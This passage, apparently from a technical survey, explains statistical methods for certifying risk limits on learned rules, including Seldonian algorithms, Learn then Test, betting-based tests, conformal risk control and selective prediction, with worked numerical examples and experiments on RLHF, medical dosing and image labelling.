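Philip Thomas and colleagues built this split into a general design for learning algorithms. Their 2015 algorithms for digital marketing changed a policy only if they could show with high probability that the expected return would rise. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that those algorithms allowed no other constraint. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms that let users define the behaviour they want to prevent. It calls them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

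A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the rule that the algorithm returns, and g measures the undesirable behaviour. Setting g(f) = R(f) − α gives the certificate for a risk constraint. Users can impose several constraints, each with its own failure probability.

The algorithm divides the data in two. Candidate selection uses one part to find a single rule that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. The safety test computes an upper bound on g from the other part. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

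Candidate selection usually tightens the constraint by a margin, because a candidate that barely meets the limit on the first part of the data will often fail the safety test on the second. If the margin is too small, more candidates fail the test, but the chance of returning a bad rule is still at most δ, whatever the margin. The margin therefore doesn't have to cover the largest error in the class, whereas Rigollet and Tong's did.

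Some versions replace the exact safety test with an approximation such as Student's t-test, which assumes that the average loss follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call these versions quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is good in the running case, where it gives an upper bound of 0.0446 instead of 0.0449. It can fail badly when errors are rare and the sample is small. For example, if a rule has a risk of 6%, 29% of samples of 20 cases will contain no errors. The average loss and the sample variance are then both 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0.

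"Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines" (2019) first tested methods for predicting the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from their scores on nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% confidence.

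A second experiment used the same data to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian classifiers satisfied the chosen definition in all trials and lost little accuracy. Two other fairness methods each violated at least one definition. One of them, Fairlearn, uses the Lagrangian approach of Agarwal and colleagues.

The third experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The data came from an initial dosing policy, and the constraint was that a new policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though the algorithm's objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present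 these experiments as proof of principle and say nobody should use the learned policies in a clinic.

A safety test can only accept or reject a candidate rule. Prinster and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solutions it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else trained. Their own method, like the thresholding methods below, adjusts an existing model until it meets the risk limit.

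### A safety test for language models

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training raises the language model's expected reward. An extension called Safe RLHF also trains a cost model on judgements of harmfulness and limits the average cost during training, but it does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit on new prompts.

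In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a Seldonian safety test to RLHF. During training, they require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to be at most the limit. They set the multiple higher than the test requires because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same prompts, so the best one looks safer than it is (the winner's curse). They then run the finished model on held-out prompts and use a t-test to decide whether to release it.

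They ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing a failure probability of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. Thirty trials without a failure are only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. Because no candidate needed to be rejected, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test detects unsafe ones.

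Another experiment, with a model of 3 billion parameters, tested each of five increasingly strict limits once. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, and the new method met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged the new method's less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

The certificate bounds only the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model misses. It is also valid only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid refusals would violate that condition.

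### One hypothesis for each candidate

Many systems have a setting that a developer can adjust after training, such as the score above which a classifier reports a disease. In the risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues, this setting is λ. Raising λ enlarges the set of possible answers and never increases the risk, so, as explained earlier, the search over λ needs no extra safety margin. With 5,000 held-out cases, a developer can choose the smallest λ such that it and every larger value tested give at most 224 errors, even when comparing 1,000 values.

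Many risks don't behave this way. If an image-labelling system reports fewer labels, the share of false labels among those it reports may rise or fall. The Learn then Test method of Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore tests each setting separately, with the null hypothesis that its risk is above α, and certifies the setting if that hypothesis is rejected. If the probability of any false rejection is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified rule meets the limit, and the developer may choose among them on any grounds.

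Each test needs a p-value, an upper limit on the probability that a rule with a risk above α would look at least as good as this one did. For 0/1 losses, the binomial distribution gives the p-value exactly. For other losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smaller of two limits, which is valid because both limit the same probability. One is a stronger form of Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−n·kl(R̂‖α)), where kl is the divergence between error rates used in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The other, due to Vidmantas Bentkus, is e ≈ 2.72 times the binomial probability, with the total loss rounded up to a whole number.

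The next table compares these p-values for a measured loss of 4% on 5,000 cases. The last column shows how many candidates the list could have under the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | p-value | Candidates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simple form | 0.37 | none |
| Hoeffding, stronger form | 0.0036 | about 14 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.0013 | about 40 |
| Exact binomial | 0.00046 | about 108 |

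Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni correction by testing the candidates in an order chosen before anyone sees the held-out data, usually from safest to riskiest. Each test uses the full δ, and the procedure stops at the first candidate that fails. The procedure can certify a candidate whose risk is above α only if it certifies the first such candidate in the order. Which candidate that is doesn't depend on the held-out data, so the inequality for a single fixed rule limits the chance of a false certificate to δ.

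The order of testing affects only how many good rules the procedure finds. If the risk first falls and then rises along the sequence, a test that starts at an end where the risk is too high stops immediately. To avoid this, the developer can start from several points and divide δ among them. With 20 starting points and 5,000 cases, each candidate may make up to 207 errors, so the rule in the running example passes wherever testing reaches it. A more general scheme arranges the candidates in a network and redistributes each certified candidate's share of δ to its neighbours.

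In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply threshold testing to data labelling. Their system sends easy items to a fast language model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people, whose labels it treats as correct. On a set of mathematics problems, with a 5% limit on labelling errors, it cost 79% less than having people label everything. Their default bound relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee holds only for large samples, though they note that a Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein bound could replace it. Because pairs of thresholds don't form a single sequence, a developer would also have to fix a path through them in advance to use the argument above.

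### Betting against the limit

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas base their tests on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the rule's losses will average less than α. After each held-out case, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + b(α − ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that case and b is the size of the bet. The gambler can change b before each case, but b must stay between 0 and 1/(1 − α) so that the money never becomes negative.

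If the true risk is α or more, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one unit. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the developer can therefore certify the rule as soon as the gambler has 20 units.

In the running case, a bet of b = 0.21 multiplies the wealth by about 0.80 after each error and 1.0105 after each correct decision. With 200 errors in 5,000 cases, the gambler ends with about 280 units, so the rule passes. At a steady error rate of 4%, about 2,700 cases would be enough. This is twice as many as the exact binomial test needs, but that test requires a sample size chosen in advance, while the gambler can stop at any time. The bet of 0.21 suits a rule with a 4% error rate, which the developer could have estimated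 from the training half. A poor estimate slows the growth of the wealth but does not invalidate the certificate.

The method does best on graded losses with low variance. The tumour-outlining rule described earlier has an average loss of 4% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. For this rule, a gambler who always makes the largest permitted bet reaches 20 units after about 290 cases. Maurer and Pontil's bound needs about 950, because in small samples most of its margin comes from the range term, which allows for large losses that have not yet been seen. Betting needs no such term, because a large loss reduces the gambler's money when it occurs.

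To get an upper bound on the risk instead of a yes-or-no answer, the developer runs a separate game for each possible value of the risk and discards the values for which the gambler reaches 20 units. This takes more computation than a formula, and if the bets depend on earlier losses, the result changes with the order of the cases.

### Testing compared with a uniform bound

Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared their tests with a uniform relative-deviation bound on the same held-out data. They improved the bound's constants with recent inequalities and certified every setting whose upper bound was below α.

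In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 1,000 settings, the risk fell towards the middle of the range and then rose, and neighbouring settings had correlated losses. With a 20% risk limit and a failure probability of 10%, both the Bonferroni correction and fixed-sequence testing certified settings up to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the uniform bound certified none. With a 10% risk limit, neither test certified any settings.

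The methods differed much less on MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, when the limit on the share of false labels was 50%. The median number of labels per photograph was five under the uniform bound and the Bonferroni correction, and six under fixed-sequence testing. With a limit this loose, the extra slack excludes few useful thresholds. At stricter limits, the uniform bound was very conservative until the sample reached about 100,000 cases.

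The next table makes the same comparison for the running case, but with the relative-deviation bound given earlier instead of their improved version. It shows how many errors are allowed in 5,000 cases with a 0/1 loss and a 5% limit.

| Method | Rules covered | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | one | 224 |
| Fixed-sequence testing | any ordered list | 224 |
| Fixed-sequence testing, 20 starts | any ordered list | 207 |
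| Bonferroni correction | 1,000 | 191 |
| Relative-deviation bound | all score thresholds | 133 |

A uniform bound gives an upper limit on the risk of every rule, including rules with risk far from α that nobody would use. Certification is an easier problem because it only requires testing whether a rule's risk is above α, and fixed-sequence testing doesn't test candidates after the first failure. The extra information from a uniform bound is worth the added difficulty when a developer can't say in advance which rules or which risk limit will matter.

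### Limits chosen after seeing the data

Developers often choose the risk limit after seeing the results. They may plot how missed cases and false alarms vary with a threshold, pick a reasonable compromise, and then want a guarantee for that threshold. A bound that assumes the threshold was fixed in advance is not valid for a threshold chosen this way.

Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, measured the effect of using the data to choose the risk limit. They chose an image classifier's threshold to minimize the sum of its measured false negative and false positive rates, and used the ordinary single-threshold bound as the limit on the false negative rate. With 300 or 500 cases, the true rate exceeded the limit on 14% of samples, although the nominal failure probability was 10%. The excess is modest, but their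 rule for choosing the threshold was simple, and a developer who searches for an attractive limit could exceed the nominal probability by more.

For losses that never increase with the threshold, they prove that a uniform bound costs very little. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold t satisfies

R(t) ≤ R̂(t) + √( (1 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 5,000 cases, the slack is 0.0200, compared with 0.0173 from Hoeffding's inequality for one threshold. For 0/1 losses, the added 1 disappears and the two slacks are equal. A Hoeffding union bound over 1,000 unrelated rules would give 0.0315. The slack is smaller for such a family because its rules are so closely related that their errors can't vary much independently.

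Like Hoeffding's inequality, the bound ignores the variance. Its slack is 0.0173, so a rule in the running case could make only 163 errors, while an exact test for a limit fixed in advance allows 224. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also propose a bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate the largest error over the thresholds of interest. This method adapts to the variance and can ignore thresholds whose risk is too high to be useful. In their experiment with 500 cases, its limits were on average only about one percentage point higher than those from the invalid method. The bootstrap guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold exactly in a finite sample.

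### Conformal risk control and its monotonicity condition

Conformal risk control guarantees the risk constraint only on average. With 5,000 held-out cases, it allows up to 249 errors, compared with 224 for the exact test. Like risk-controlling prediction sets, it requires that raising λ never increases the loss, but it requires this for every individual case.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a short proof that shows where it matters that the loss never increases with λ. Suppose someone could add the new case to the sample and choose the smallest λ with an average loss of at most α on all n + 1 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would be at most α. In practice, the new case's loss is unknown, so the method uses the worst possible value instead, which gives a λ at least as large. If the loss never increases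 with λ, the expected loss is still at most α.

Without monotonicity, a larger λ may be worse. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* examines an extreme example in which the candidates' losses are independent, the last candidate has a risk of 0, and all the others have the same risk above α. If that risk is 6% and α is 5%, then with 5,000 cases each bad candidate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With 100 bad candidates, the method usually reaches the safe one, and the expected loss is about 0.6%. With 10,000 bad candidates, one of them almost always passes first, and the expected loss is about 6%.

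The paper proves that, for m candidates and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n ln(2m)) ),

provided the last candidate has a risk of at most α. With 1,000 candidates and 5,000 cases, this is 0.029. A developer can subtract it from the limit and apply the method to the stricter target of 2.1%, which the last candidate must then meet as well. The selected rule could then make at most 102 errors. This is far stricter than the 191 allowed by the Bonferroni correction, although that method gives a high-probability guarantee. The correction here comes from Hoeffding's inequality, while the Bonferroni figure uses exact binomial probabilities.

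A matching lower bound shows that the excess can be of order √(ln m / n). For any limit, there are distributions on which the unadjusted method, which takes the first candidate that appears to pass, exceeds the limit by at least a constant times this amount once n is large enough. This doesn't show that every method must have an excess this large. With a good order, fixed-sequence testing can avoid the dependence on m for a high-probability guarantee.

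In an experiment on detecting objects in photographs, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a 33% limit, the unadjusted method exceeded the limit on about 48% of random splits. Subtracting the correction reduced this to about 1% but raised the average number of reported objects from 5.1 to 8.7. Another method makes the loss monotone by replacing each loss with its largest value at any higher threshold. That method exceeded the limit on about 2% of splits and reported 12.6 objects on average.

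Angelopoulos instead measures how much the chosen setting depends on any one case. If removing a case changes the average loss by at most β in expectation, the method can use α − β as its target. This correction can be much smaller than one that covers the whole grid, but β depends on the unknown distribution, and estimating it by resampling gives up the finite-sample guarantee. In the photograph experiment, this version still exceeded the limit on 45% of splits.

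### Several risks at once

A system may have to meet several risk limits, such as one on missed objects and another on wrong labels. In Learn then Test, a candidate must pass a separate test for each risk, so its overall p-value is the largest of the separate p-values. Each test can use the candidate's full share of δ, because a candidate that violates a limit can be certified only if it falsely passes the test for that limit.

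If a lender must keep the error rate at or below 5% in each of ten groups of 1,000 people, dividing δ among the groups allows up to 32 errors in each under the exact binomial test. A joint certificate for a single fixed rule doesn't require dividing δ, so it allows up to 38 errors in each group. A good rule must still pass all ten tests, so it needs error rates well below 5% to have a high probability of passing.

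Angelopoulos and colleagues ran their largest experiment on a system that finds, outlines and names objects in photographs. They tested 6,250 combinations of three settings on 3,000 images, with a separate limit on the errors in each task. The selected combinations met all three limits. Two of the risks were well below their limits because the method of choosing among the certified combinations prioritized the third.

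With many combinations, the Bonferroni correction makes each test much stricter. A developer can instead use part of the held-out data to find a promising path through the combinations, then use the rest to test only the combinations on that path. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiple testing by using the structure of a particular problem. Its system passes a language model's response through a series of filters, and the first filter that detects a problem determines what happens, such as refusing to answer or adding a warning. The filters have an order of priority, so the method can set their thresholds one at a time.

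The method's guarantee holds on average, as in conformal risk control, and the method uses all but about 1/n of each permitted risk. In an experiment with three constraints, each risk was close to its target. The meaning of the limits depends on the losses that the developer assigns to the filters. In the paper's simplest example, they cap the loss from refusing and from generating a second response. Such a limit keeps the system from intervening too often, but it doesn't guarantee that the responses the system lets through are safe.

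### Rules that can decline to answer

A selective rule answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to someone else. The relevant risk is the average loss among the cases it answers, E[AL]/E[A], where L is the loss and A is 1 if the rule answers and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can raise or lower this ratio, so methods for monotone losses don't apply.

For 0/1 losses, Learn then Test uses the answered cases as the sample. If a rule answers 1,000 of 5,000 held-out cases and errs on 40 of them, the upper bound is about 5.2%, so the rule fails a 5% limit. The measured loss is 4%, as in the running case, but the test has only a fifth of the data.

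Angelopoulos applies the stability argument to the same problem and gets a guarantee that holds on average. For limits below 50%, the correction β is 2(1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that removing one case can move the threshold. If E[K] is 3, β is about 0.001 for 5,000 cases. K is usually small when the model ranks its answers well, because the error rate then rises steadily as the rule answers less certain cases. If many thresholds have an error rate close to the limit, removing one case can move the threshold far. β measures excess errors over all cases, so the developer has to divide it by the share of cases answered to get the excess among the answers.

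A rule that can decline to answer may meet a risk limit by answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore jointly certify the risk among answered cases, a minimum share of cases answered, and the value of the answers minus a penalty for declining. The certificate covers every pair of settings on a finite grid, so the developer can pick the certified pair with the highest guaranteed value.

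Working with Z = A(L − α) avoids the ratio, because the mean of Z is at most 0 exactly when the risk among answered cases is at most α. Z is 0 whenever the rule declines, so its variance is small when the rule seldom answers, and an empirical Bernstein bound uses this small variance to bound the mean more tightly. In the example with 1,000 answers, Maurer and Pontil's bound for one fixed pair gives a slack of 0.025 after division by the share answered, compared with 0.087 from Hoeffding's inequality. When the share answered falls by a factor of four, Hoeffding's slack grows fourfold, while the variance term in Maurer and Pontil's bound only doubles.

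For 0/1 losses, the exact binomial test on the answered cases is tighter than either, with a slack of 0.012. Yu and Liu acknowledge that tests for a single pair, including betting-based ones, can do better than their bound in some settings. Their method's main advantages are that it handles graded losses and covers all three quantities.

In their experiments, the method could certify rules that answered 22 percentage points more cases than a Hoeffding-based method allowed on one image-segmentation dataset, but the Hoeffding-based method did better on another. They also prove that the chosen pair is nearly as valuable as the best certified one. A stronger guarantee compares it with the best pair that someone who knew the true distribution could choose, but this guarantee was vacuous at the settings they highlight.
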